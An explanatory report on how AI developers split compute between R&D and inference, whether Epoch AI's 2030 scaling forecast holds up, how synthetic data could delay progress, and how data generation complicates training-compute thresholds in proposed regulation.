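Estimates exist for a few companies. Epoch AI based the table's figures for OpenAI in 2024 on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter. It took Anthropic's figures from press reports, and those of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock market filings.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
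|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's R&D share then fell. The company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

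These figures leave out some inference, such as the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including this would raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%, and by 50% at most. If the rest was evenly split in 2025, inference would account for 60% of the total, or at most 67%.

At OpenAI, Anthropic and MiniMax, the R&D and inference budgets are within a factor of four of each other, roughly as Epoch AI's argument predicts. Z.ai spent 20 times as much on R&D as on inference, but it may have been training for customers it did not yet have. Half a year's accounts are also a poor test of a rule about a model's whole lifetime.

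Growth in training budgets can raise training's share of any company's compute in a given year. If these budgets grow fourfold a year and this year's users run last year's model, training takes four times as much compute as inference, even when each model uses equal amounts for the two over its lifetime. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in August 2024, used this kind of reasoning to forecast that about 80% of available compute would go to training. OpenAI's training share was close to 80% in 2024 but well below it in 2025, although its total compute roughly quadrupled in each year.

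The comparison also depends on what counts as training. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, over slightly different periods from those in the table. In 2024, OpenAI spent almost three times as much on R&D compute as on inference, but its spending on final runs was only about a quarter of its spending on inference. The budget rule applies to R&D as a whole if the need for experiments grows in proportion to the final run, but only to final runs if experiments are a fixed cost. The published figures aren't enough to determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

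None of these estimates separates data generation from other R&D. The September 2026 announcement gives only total capacity for Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, but neither figure is split between training, data generation and serving users.

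### A better model with less training compute

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and attributed the drop to new training methods for reasoning. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the stages that follow it. With the new methods, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and still spend $2 million on post-training.

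OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments or the post-training data to do so. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but it is unclear how much that affected the decision. The saving in training compute applies only to the final run. OpenAI's R&D compute spending probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

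Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again, because post-training was growing so quickly that it would soon take up a large part of the budget. GPT-6 models are now in use, but the prediction is hard to check because, as Epoch AI noted in May 2026, there has been little data on the training of closed frontier models since early 2025.

### The 2030 forecast and its record

In its August 2024 forecast, Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, with power as the first constraint and chips as the second.

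| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Minimum time per training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Data has by far the widest range. Epoch AI estimated that the roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that developers would reach this "data wall" in about five years. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, so the forecast relied on something besides one pass over existing web text. Epoch AI expected images, audio and video to roughly triple the available data. It also speculated that synthetic data could add substantially more, but did not include this in the range.

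The largest known training run fits the forecast's trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives almost exactly that figure. The limit for web text is 160 times higher than Grok 4's compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, the largest run would reach that limit in late 2028, so the part of the forecast about data remains untested.

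In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. This doesn't refute the 2024 forecast, which was about what would be feasible. But a forecast of capabilities based only on the size of the largest training run would have missed most of the gain from reasoning.

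Growth in compute may also slow before text runs out. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers added chips faster.

### Three expectations about data

Some frontier developers have said that data already limits them more than compute does. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes the model's team as saying they were "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce". It also reports their estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people to learn the same things. On this view, more compute will bring smaller and smaller gains until developers find methods that learn more from each token.

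GPT-5 is some evidence against an imminent halt, since OpenAI soon found a way to improve its models without a larger pre-training run. METR's more recent assessment of Anthropic is further evidence. According to Globaia, METR reported in November 2026 that it saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. The assessment covers only one company and one year, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

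Epoch AI expects synthetic data and other media to provide enough data for the largest runs of 2030. In that case, the data shortage would mainly mean that developers need more compute. Ruiloba Portilla gives a reason to expect this extra compute to fall. Model size relative to what the Chinchilla rule recommends has been falling to about 0.58 times its previous value each year, so generating long chains of reasoning for training takes less compute. He calls the evidence that developers use such chains to improve successive models circumstantial. The main uncertainty is whether synthetic text stays useful as models grow. If Qin and colleagues' scaling law holds for large models, no amount of compute spent on rewriting will replace the missing text.

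A third expectation is that progress will depend less on text and more on tasks where software can check the results. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* argues that broader abilities will probably require much larger and better environments and rewards for reinforcement learning. The commercial success of programming agents fits this view, because tests can check much of their work. You and Bye suggest that these agents crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, which may explain why revenue growth accelerated in 2026.

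This would replace the shortage of text with a shortage of good tasks. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, and gives having to build environments as one reason they could not go faster. Progress would also be uneven, since a model that gets better at programming does not necessarily learn more rare facts.

### How much delay generation would cause

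If generation makes training f times as expensive and a developer's compute grows fivefold a year, the developer reaches any given effective scale later by

delay = ln f / ln 5 years

Effective scale here means the result the same training run would give with fresh human text. Training on a token takes 1.7 times as much compute when the developer rewrites text with an equal-sized model, and 7.7 times as much when the developer generates checked answers with a 5% pass rate. The table applies these factors to three cases. In the last case, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 820 trillion tokens and the developer has 500 trillion tokens of human text, so 39% of the text is synthetic.

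| Training text | Delay at 1.7 times | Delay at 7.7 times |
|---|---|---|
| All synthetic, each token as useful as a fresh one | 4 months | 15 months |
| All synthetic, each token half as useful | 9 months | 20 months |
| 39% synthetic, each token as useful as a fresh one | 2 months | 10 months |

If the tokens are half as useful, the developer has to generate and train on twice as many, so the compute for both steps doubles. If annual growth slowed to 3.6-fold, the delays in the first row would rise to 5 and 19 months.

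If each useful token takes more compute by a fixed factor, every later milestone arrives later by the same amount of time, but the growth rate doesn't change. If the factor keeps rising, progress slows. Suppose developers have to move to harder problems each year, and the lower pass rates double the total compute needed per useful token annually. If developers' compute grew fivefold a year, effective scale would then grow only 2.5-fold a year.

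The delays are short compared with the uncertainty about when text will run out. The calculation depends much more on the assumption that developers can make enough useful synthetic text. Checked answers, for example, can't supply the facts and styles of the missing web pages with any of these amounts of compute.

### Rules based on training compute

Some proposals for regulating AI use training compute to estimate how capable a model is likely to be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and oversight, and a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training.

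Extra inference weakens such limits because a model below the threshold can match a somewhat larger one by using more compute per answer. Ruiloba Portilla still considers the limits useful because models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget he examined.

Data generation is harder to deal with, because it uses compute before training begins. Suppose a rule sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but counts only the final training run. A developer could use 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train on generated answers that have passed a check. If only 5% of answers pass, generating enough of them with a model of the same size would take another 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The project would comply while using about seven times the limit. Counting generation would close this gap, but regulators would have to decide how to divide the compute for a dataset that several models share, and whether to count the compute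 used to train the generator.

Better methods cause a separate problem for rules based on training compute. A threshold between the training compute of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, which was newer and better at many tasks. Such rules therefore need regular revision, or tests of what the finished models can do.
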